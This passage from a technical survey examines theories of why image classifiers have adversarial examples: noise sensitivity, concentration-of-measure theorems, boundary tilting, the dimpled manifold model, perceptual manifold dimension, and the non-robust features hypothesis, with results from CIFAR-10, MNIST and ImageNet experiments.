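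Ford and colleagues conclude that networks fail in noise often enough to explain adversarial examples without any strange property of the decision boundary. This leaves open why networks fail in noise. Training on noise does not fully prevent these failures. A CIFAR-10 network they trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

They also prove a result that doesn't require a flat boundary. By an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1−μ) of an error, for any classifier. The result doesn't limit how far the clean image at their centre is from an error. In 150,528 dimensions the length of the noise varies by only about 0.7σ, so a classifier that errs on exactly the points more than 389.6σ from the clean image would still misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies. The link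 between noise and adversarial examples of clean images therefore rests on a regularity observed in networks, and it has exceptions. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations without doing any better in noise.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied the same relationship by first finding a small adversarial perturbation for each image, then trying 2,000 random perturbations up to several times as long. On networks that distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, the attack worked on about 90% of test images. Random perturbations fooled the network on 0.17% of those images when they were up to twice as long as the attack, 2.6% when up to five times as long, and 41% when up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network called ResNet50, random perturbations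 up to ten times as long succeeded for only 2.5% of vulnerable images. If the decision boundary is flat, 2,000 tries should have an even chance of success when the noise is about 16 times as long as the shortest attack for CIFAR-10 and 114 times as long for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks were more sensitive to noise than that, but the argument does predict the large difference between the two datasets.

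### Theorems that cover any classifier

Three other papers from 2018 extend the argument beyond spheres. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, assumes that a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian random numbers. *The curse of concentration in robust learning*, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, assumes that the data distribution is concentrated. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, assumes that each class has a bounded density on a sphere or in the cube of all images with colour values between 0 and 1. *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), summarises the first two results.

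| Result | Assumption about the data | Classifiers covered | Most inputs lie close to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | Any with some error | An error |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function of Gaussian numbers | Any | A change of label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Strongly concentrated | Any with some error | An error |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a sphere or cube | Any | A change of label |

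The cube theorem takes a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε in the L2 norm, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This is the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give after correcting a misprint in the exponent. U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. If a class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and more than 99% of its members would be within an L2 distance of 1 of a point with a different label. A perturbation of length 1 is a root-mean-square change of about 4.6/255 per value in an image with 3,072 colour values, and about 0.7/255 in an image with 150,528. The change per value shrinks because the L2 distance in the theorem stays the same as dimensions are added.

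The theorem applies even to a classifier that labels every point in the cube correctly. For such a classifier, an input that crosses into another class belongs to that class, so a nearby change of label shows that the classes are close together. The altered input is an adversarial example in the usual sense only if a person would still give it the original label.

The cube theorem is weak for the norm used in most work on image classifiers, which limits the largest change to any colour value. For example, the region where the first colour value is below 0.5 fills half the cube. Allowing every value to change by up to 8/255 extends this region to only 53% of the cube, because the changes to the other 3,071 values in a CIFAR-10 image have no effect. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and show that it comes from the cube itself, not only from their proof.

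### Whether real images meet the assumptions

The value of U for photographs is likely to be enormous. If a class fills half the range of each of k colour values and the full range of the rest, then U = 2ᵏ. At ε = 10, the size Shafahi and colleagues use to illustrate attacks on ImageNet, the guarantee disappears once k reaches 460 of an image's 150,528 colour values. Neighbouring pixels in photographs constrain one another far more than this example assumes.

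Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) make a related objection in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. Most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but the natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs a network assigns to that class. If those images all lie near the centre of the region, a theorem about most points does not apply to them.

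Shafahi and colleagues reject the idea that the number of dimensions alone determines the limit on robustness. They prove that replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, once distances are rescaled to the larger image. They also compared MNIST enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, probably because CIFAR-10 images are more varied, which means a lower U. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

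Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their theorem could carry over to MNIST by using a hypothetical set of errors, the most extreme 1% of images along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a test image to this set was 6.59 in the L2 norm. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but an average distance of only 1.3. Any theorem that ties a 1% error rate to a distance on MNIST must therefore allow distances of at least 6.59, about five times what this network achieved. An adversarially trained network reached an estimated distance of 5.0 at an error rate of 1.4%. Most of an ordinary network's vulnerability on MNIST therefore comes from where its errors lie rather than how many it makes.

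Three later papers estimated the concentration function of MNIST and CIFAR-10 directly (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021; Zhang and Evans, 2022). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that these datasets contain only small images, so the estimates cannot show how concentration changes with resolution.

In *Adversarial examples might be avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. If the classes are localized and also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. (The paper uses the word "concentrated", which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues changed to "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.)

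Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization on three collections of images: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. For each class they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which they vary, and calculated its volume. For an average class of seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the box had the volume of a cube with sides of 0.45. At 96 × 96 pixels the sides shrank to 0.05. If λ is the negative logarithm of that side length, the cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when

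$$\pi\gamma>\lambda$$

where γ is the mean squared change per colour value. The smallest λ they found for any class was 0.66, which would require an average change of about 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 1. Real attacks need a change of 0.01 or less.

The volume estimates are rough. To fit a box in up to 27,648 dimensions, the team generated at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and filtering as few as 300 originals, so the boxes are probably too small. But the estimate of λ would have to be about 2,000 times too high for the theorem to apply to typical attacks. This is good evidence that the cube theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable on natural images, but not that a robust classifier exists, because that also depends on how far apart the classes are, which nobody has a practical way to measure for real image distributions.

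### Resolution and targeted attacks

Although the theorem does not apply, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks get easier at higher resolution. They shrank large photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels per side, keeping the content the same, and trained 192 networks with four architectures and several defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the generated pictures.

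These figures lie between two simple predictions for images with 39 times as many colour values. If the L2 distance to an error stayed constant, as in the cube theorem with a fixed U, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. If the extra pixels were only copies and training found the best classifier, the mean squared change would stay the same. The measurements cover particular trained networks, so they don't show whether the best possible classifier also gets worse.

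The same team extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. The target region may fill much less than half of the cube, so the proof first expands it until it covers at least half and then applies the usual argument. If the region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, the first step adds no more than

$$\varepsilon_0=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

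to the L2 distance. For a region that fills a thousandth of the cube this is about 1.5, however many dimensions there are, so its relative cost vanishes as images get larger.

This theorem also assumes the bounded density that the photographs appear to lack. The experiments support the theorem only partly. At 64 × 64 pixels, targeted attacks needed between 3.5 and 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones. At 400 × 400, the ratio had fallen to 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food. For the generated pictures, it fell at first but then rose to 3.9. The team suggests that the perturbations to these pictures are so small that the ratio is sensitive to numerical errors.

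### Concentration in the weights

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the data or the networks. Other theoretical work avoids assumptions about the data by applying concentration of measure to a network's random initial weights. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that, for a fixed input, most untrained networks assign a different label to some nearby input.

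The proof relies on symmetry. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input is equivalent to drawing another, equally likely network. If the activation functions are odd (negating the input negates the output), each label applies to half of the rotated inputs. Because the set of rotations is concentrated, almost every rotated input lies close to both halves, so almost every random network changes its label near the original input. Daniely proves a slightly weaker version for rectified linear units.

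The guaranteed distance shrinks with √d, where d is the number of values at each position of the input. A fully connected network treats the whole image as one position. With 150,528 values and odd activations, a change of about 3% of the image's length is enough to change the label in at least 95% of such networks. A convolutional network on a colour photograph has only three values per position, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The proof also does not show how to find the adversarial example, although earlier work on random fully connected networks showed that a single gradient step can find one.

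These results show that a network can be vulnerable before training starts, but not that an accurate network must be vulnerable, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the classes. Whether training removes this vulnerability has to be tested experimentally. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also traced the growth of the gradient with image size to the initial weights, and found that this growth persisted after ordinary training.

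## Arguments from the position of the decision boundary relative to the data

Concentration theorems cover every possible classifier, so where their assumptions hold, no better decision boundary exists. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the particular boundary that training produces. They observe that natural images lie in or near a low-dimensional region of the input space, which they call the data manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variation between images. Training and test images all come from the manifold, so standard accuracy depends only on where the boundary crosses it. Away from the manifold, the boundary can pass very close to the images without causing test errors.

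### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that decision boundaries tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and its sign determines the class. The second has a standard deviation of 0.001 and is irrelevant to the class. A vertical boundary through the origin classifies every input correctly and lies at a distance of 1 from the input (1, 0).

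Now rotate the boundary by 81 degrees, so that it nearly lies along the data. The input (1, 0) is only 0.16 from the new boundary, and the shortest way across is almost entirely along the second coordinate. Yet few inputs change label. If both coordinates are normally distributed, the share that does is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\tan\theta\right)$$

where θ is the angle of rotation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. Here it is 0.2%. At 89 degrees the distance falls to 0.017 and the share rises to 1.8%. If the second coordinate did not vary at all, no label would change at any angle below 90 degrees. In two dimensions random noise would often cross such a boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions it has very little effect along any one direction.

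Tanay and Griffin traced the tilt to overfitting. In their set of images with one noisy half and one black or white half, they replaced 5% of the images with random pixels, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5%. When they allowed a linear support vector machine to misclassify some training images, its weight vector was within 3 degrees of the line joining the two class averages. When they forced it to fit every training image, the weight vector was 87 degrees from that line, and the perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for GoogLeNet. A linear model can therefore have either meaningful or noise-like adversarial perturbations, depending on how closely it fits the training data.

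On MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle grew from 4 to 83 degrees as they weakened the regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits the training data. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. But adversarial examples can exist without the kind of overfitting that raises test error. When they rescaled the images so that every direction had the same variance, and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the classifier had a test error of only 1.5%. A change of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could still fool it, because the rescaling had magnified directions in which the original images barely vary.

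The extension to deep networks was a hypothesis based on how similar the perturbations look. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. Because the loss gradient is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, it would then lie along the manifold, which could explain why people find the gradients of adversarially trained networks easier to interpret.

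### The dimpled manifold model

A flat boundary, tilted or not, cannot separate classes that alternate like the squares of a chessboard. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel trained a network to separate clusters of red and blue points arranged in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The network's curved boundary ran along the sheet, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, instead of forming vertical walls between clusters. Each red point was therefore a tiny vertical step from the blue side, even though the nearest blue points were much farther away along the sheet.

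In their account, training has two phases. In the first, which they call clinging, the decision boundary moves close to the manifold, because training pushes it only where it is on the wrong side of a point, and mostly towards the manifold. In the second, the boundary forms shallow dimples around the training points. If the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dimples are enough to separate neighbouring points of different classes, but the same steepness puts adversarial examples very close to those points. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

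Under the model, perturbations look like noise because a step perpendicular to the manifold does not lead towards images of another class. However, an appendix to the paper attributes much of this appearance to the L-infinity norm. Attacks in that norm change unimportant pixels as much as important ones, while L2 perturbations tend to follow the outline of the object.

Both phases are easy to see in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small before training.

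To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They then restricted PGD to directions along the manifold or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed perturbations only 1–3% longer than unrestricted ones. The table shows how much farther attacks along the manifold had to go. Its last column gives the square root of the ratio of input dimensions to manifold dimensions, which is the multiple to expect if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction.

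| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Input dimensions | Distance along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | Expected for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive off the manifold than a random gradient would make it. The others were at least as sensitive to a typical direction along the manifold as to a typical perpendicular one, but there are more than 40 times as many perpendicular directions. An ideal classifier would ignore the perpendicular directions, so the networks do have the fault that the model describes. The results give much less support to the claim that training makes networks especially steep in those directions. The manifolds are also rough approximations. The reconstructed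 CIFAR-10 images were an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, while adversarial examples along the manifold were only 1.87 away.

Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as an open problem but suggest that the shared shape of the image manifold may help explain it.

### A proof for data in a linear subspace

Melamed and colleagues proved that a network can remain sensitive to directions off the data manifold after training, even though training does not increase that sensitivity. In their setting, the data lie exactly in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. The network has one hidden layer of m rectified linear units and random initial weights of the standard size. Gradient descent trains only the first layer.

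Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it never changes. It has no effect on the training data, but it does affect inputs outside the subspace. If k units are active at some input in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient there has a length of at least

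$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half the units active and data that fill 216 of 3,072 dimensions, this is about 0.48. Inputs whose coordinates have a size of about 1 have a length of √d, or 55 in this case. The network's output at the training points closest to the boundary grows much more slowly with d, because training almost stops once it classifies them with a comfortable margin. In high dimensions, a perturbation much shorter than the input should therefore be enough to change the label.

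Overfitting does not explain why a neural network's decision boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images do not vary, because such a tilt does not improve the fit. The tilt can come from initialization, since the network starts with random weights in every direction and fitting the training images does not require removing the unused ones. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine had no such tilt because its weights are a combination of training images, so they have no component in those directions.

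A steep gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, so a second theorem constructs one. It uses the leftover random weights to build a perturbation that strengthens the units voting for the wrong class without strengthening the others. The same direction, with its sign reversed for the other class, works for every input in the subspace. The theorem requires

$$\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$$

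For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, this requirement allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call it a limitation of their proof technique, and the bound on the gradient holds without it.

The proof suggests two remedies, smaller initial weights or an L2 penalty that shrinks all the weights at every step. To test the first, the researchers projected MNIST images onto 32 dimensions and trained three-layer networks with progressively smaller initial weights in the first layer. Unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. The remedy may not carry over to deep networks, because signals die out in them if the initial weights are much too small, as Simon-Gabriel and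 colleagues pointed out.

Real images do not lie exactly in a subspace. Images on a curved manifold can span the whole input space, in which case training changes the weights in every direction. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

Training can also pick a bad boundary when the data are not low-dimensional. Gao and colleagues analysed a task with d random points in d dimensions, each point being its own class. The network's output for a class is 1 at that class's point and 0 at all the others, so it depends only on the part of the point that is perpendicular to all the others. This part is typically about 1 in length, compared with √d for the whole point, so a small change can erase it. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. The nearest-point classifier avoids it by using the whole point, so a better boundary exists.

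### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele found in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) that regular adversarial examples leave the data manifold. When they restricted attacks to an approximation of the manifold, they still found adversarial examples, which a badly placed boundary off the manifold cannot explain. They concluded that robustness to these on-manifold attacks is essentially generalization, which makes on-manifold adversarial examples ordinary errors that an attacker has searched for.

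Salvatore and colleagues cite this result as proof that manifold accounts cannot be the full explanation. They are right, but if attacks along the manifold have to go about four to six times as far, as the distances measured by Shamir and colleagues suggest, the position of the boundary off the manifold could still explain the smallest perturbations. Concentration arguments are better suited to the on-manifold errors. In the task with two concentric spheres, for example, the attack never left the sphere that held the data.

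### The dimension of a network's classes

Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole region that a network assigns to a class, rather than the boundary near the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as every possible image to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

They sample it by starting from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9.

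They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The other method, two nearest neighbours, compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions these distances are almost equal. This method gives only a lower bound unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension.

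| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Perceptual manifold of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Perceptual manifolds of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had a ratio above 135,000 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of gibberish.

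The team argues that such a large region must come close to every image. In their simplified model, the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube, and R is the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2$$

The squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 per coordinate, so each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In simulations with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, whereas changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7. The model shows why dimension can matter, but it does not predict perturbations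 as small as real ones.

Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and lower-dimensional manifolds were farther from random noise. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Distances from natural images closely tracked distances from noise. The paper shows these trends in plots but gives no correlation coefficients. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, while nearly all other samples looked like noise.

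### Whether high dimension is a cause

The word "manifold" is slightly misleading here. A network's probabilities vary continuously with its input, so every perceptual manifold that contains any image has, strictly speaking, the full 3,072 dimensions. The estimates measure how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the sampling starts.

Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. For ordinary networks, the sampling barely changes the noise before the probability passes 0.9, so the samples are still almost uniform noise and their ratio must be close to 3,072. The high dimension and the short distance therefore largely reflect the same fact, that a small change can turn almost any input into a confident example of any class. This is nearly the same as adversarial vulnerability, but robust accuracy concerns natural images and any change of label, confident or not.

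The distance in the ellipsoid model also depends on R, so the model does not show that dimension alone is responsible either. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the expected squared distance is about 311 when R = 5 and about 13 when R = 19.

High dimension is also compatible with robustness. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-black and half-white images has no adversarial examples, because an attacker must turn 5,000 pixels grey to reach its boundary. Suppose it is confident that an image is white whenever the relevant half averages above 0.6. Random noise averages 0.5, so raising those pixels by about 0.1 is enough to make the classifier confident, and the resulting samples would still vary in nearly all of the 10,000 dimensions. The boundary is close to random noise but far from the real images. One of the 18 networks is a less extreme case, with a robust accuracy of 43.21% and participation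 ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class.

The correlations do not show whether lower dimension causes robustness or the reverse, and adversarial training could raise robust accuracy and lower the dimension separately. The fixed threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more, so the threshold selects unusually extreme inputs for a robust network and typical ones for an ordinary network. A more direct test would be to lower the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robustness improved, but none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension.

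## The claim that adversarial examples are non-robust but predictive features

In May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that natural images contain patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the correct label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with the ones people use, such as ears and tails. Some are so faint that a tiny perturbation can replace a pattern typical of dogs with one typical of cats. The network then answers "cat" because it relies on a pattern that usually predicts the right label. This is nearly the opposite of the decision-boundary accounts above, in which an attacker mostly moves images in directions that hold no information about their class.

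If this is right, a network can be vulnerable without having overfitted or learned anything false about its data.

### Useful and robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. How furry an image looks could be a feature. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

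$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ from the allowed set Δ(x) for every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. This means its average correlation with the label is positive on unmodified inputs and negative under attack.

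Suppose a classifier must tell trucks (+1) from frogs (−1). One colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1, averages 0.01 above its overall mean in trucks and 0.01 below it in frogs, and its standard deviation is 0.02. Subtracting the mean and dividing by 0.02 gives a feature f(x) whose correlation with the label y is 0.5. An attacker who can change this value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can lower y·f(x) by (8/255)/0.02, or about 1.57, on every image. The average of y·f(x) falls from 0.5 to −1.07, so a classifier that relies on this feature does worse than one that ignores it.

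Another colour value might average 0.15 above or below its mean, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its correlation with the label is also 0.5, but the same attack lowers it only to about 0.40. Standard training treats the two features alike because only their correlation on unmodified images affects the loss. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the more fragile one.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the general rule for linear features. If f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x and the data have a mean of zero, then for an L-infinity budget

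$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_1}{s}$$

The subtracted term is the shift ε‖w‖₁ from the linearity hypothesis, measured in units of the feature's ordinary variation.

The definition of a non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. Ilyas and colleagues concede that it also covers a robust feature mixed with a fragile signal that predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that every data distribution has non-robust features under this definition. Finding functions that satisfy it therefore proves little, so the case for the claim depends on experiments.

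### Training data built from a robust network

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, ordinary training on data without those features should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features of an image dataset and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to select which features to keep.

They began by adversarially training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, which is a root-mean-square change of about 2.3/255 per colour value. They treated the activations in its last hidden layer, written g(x), as the features it uses. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to solve

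$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The resulting image, x_r, produces nearly the same activations as x, and they gave it the same label. Anything else in x_r should come from the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. This assumes that the adjustment does not change the other features, which they could not check. The new images form the "robust" training set, D_R.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network, which gave the set D_NR. They then trained new networks on each set without any adversarial training and tested them on the original test images.

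| Training data and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| D_R, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| D_NR, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Constructing D_R from random noise instead of a random image raised the trained network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 to 29.40%. The team also attacked a network trained on D_R with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with a different loss function. Its accuracy levelled off and never fell by more than 2%, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the result. Part of the gap between this network and an adversarially trained one arises because the images in D_R differ from natural ones. At ε = 0.25, the network trained on D_R had a robust accuracy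 of 62.49% on unseen images altered in the same way, compared with 48.27% on natural test images.

The experiment shows that the architecture and ordinary training procedure do not make a network vulnerable on every dataset. In their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues use D_R as a counterexample to any theory that attributes vulnerability to one ingredient of training, such as stochastic gradient descent or the ResNet design, regardless of the dataset.

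This result is weaker evidence that removing non-robust features caused the improvement. An adversarially trained network shaped every image in D_R, so the images may pass on its behaviour in other ways. Ilyas and colleagues compare the method to distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a trained one. The control with D_NR shows that imitating just any network is not enough to produce the improvement. Other architectures trained on the same sets gave the same results, so the method also doesn't work by storing the first network's weights in the images.

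The images in the control, D_NR, look more like their random starting images than like the images whose labels they have, so most of them seem mislabelled to a person. A network trained on them still classifies 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Learning from adversarial examples

A second experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify ordinary images from adversarial perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 normally, chose a target class t for each training image, and used 100 PGD steps to make the network classify the image as t. The L2 budget was again 0.5, so the image looked unchanged. They then labelled the image t, so a slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "horse". They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

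The target class is random in D_rand. In D_det, it is always the next class in the list, so every image of class 3 gets the label 4. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also reports the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, with an L2 budget of 3.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
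|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to compare with chance, because 118 of the set's 203 original classes are dogs.

Engstrom and colleagues argue in their reply that if the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network, the new network would have learned to rely on that quirk. Its accuracy on the test set would then have been close to chance, because the quirk doesn't help predict the class of a natural image.

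A network trained on D_rand might succeed on natural images without using non-robust features, because the attack also changes robust ones. In their example, a single robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and it has no correlation with the random labels before the attack. An attack with a budget of 0.1 shifts the feature towards the assigned label, to 1.1 or 0.9 for a cat and to −0.9 or −1.1 for a dog. This raises the average correlation from 0 to 0.1, so a network could learn the feature's correct meaning from these shifts alone.

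D_det closes this gap because its robust features point to the wrong class. Every image labelled "dog" is now a cat, and the attack can lower the feature only from 1 to 0.9. Its correlation with the assigned label is −0.9, so a network that relies on it will classify natural cats as dogs. Accuracy above chance on natural images must therefore come from features that the attack could reverse. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, confirmed the difference between the two sets with a linear classifier restricted to robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy after training on D_rand but only 6.81% after training on D_det.

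The 43.7% for D_det is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% for D_rand. It also underestimates how much a network can learn from the perturbations, because the visible content of every image in D_det trains the network to give the wrong answer on natural images. To see whether the network had followed the perturbations or the visible content, Ilyas and colleagues counted how often it gave a natural test image the correct label and how often it gave the next label in the list, which is the label it would learn from the visible content. They repeated the test with a version of D_det whose perturbations came from an adversarially trained network.

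| Network attacked to make D_det | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the next label |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new network mostly followed the perturbations when they came from the normally trained network, but mostly followed the visible content when they came from the adversarially trained one. The feature account predicts this difference, because an adversarially trained network should have few non-robust features for an attack to change. The preference for perturbations did not hold in Nakkiran's replication with L-infinity attacks, where 23.7% of test images got the correct label and 40.4% got the next one.

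Choosing when to stop training is difficult in this experiment because images held out from D_det are also mislabelled, so accuracy on them does not measure how well the network classifies natural images. Ilyas and colleagues reported the accuracy at the end of training, not the best accuracy reached during it. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, in case they had unintentionally tuned their settings to the standard CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was 44% after training on D_det and 55% after training on D_rand.

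### Transfer between architectures

If non-robust features are properties of the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that changes them should fool all of these networks. This would also explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014. The perturbation adds the pattern of a particular class, and every model that has learned that pattern will respond the same way.

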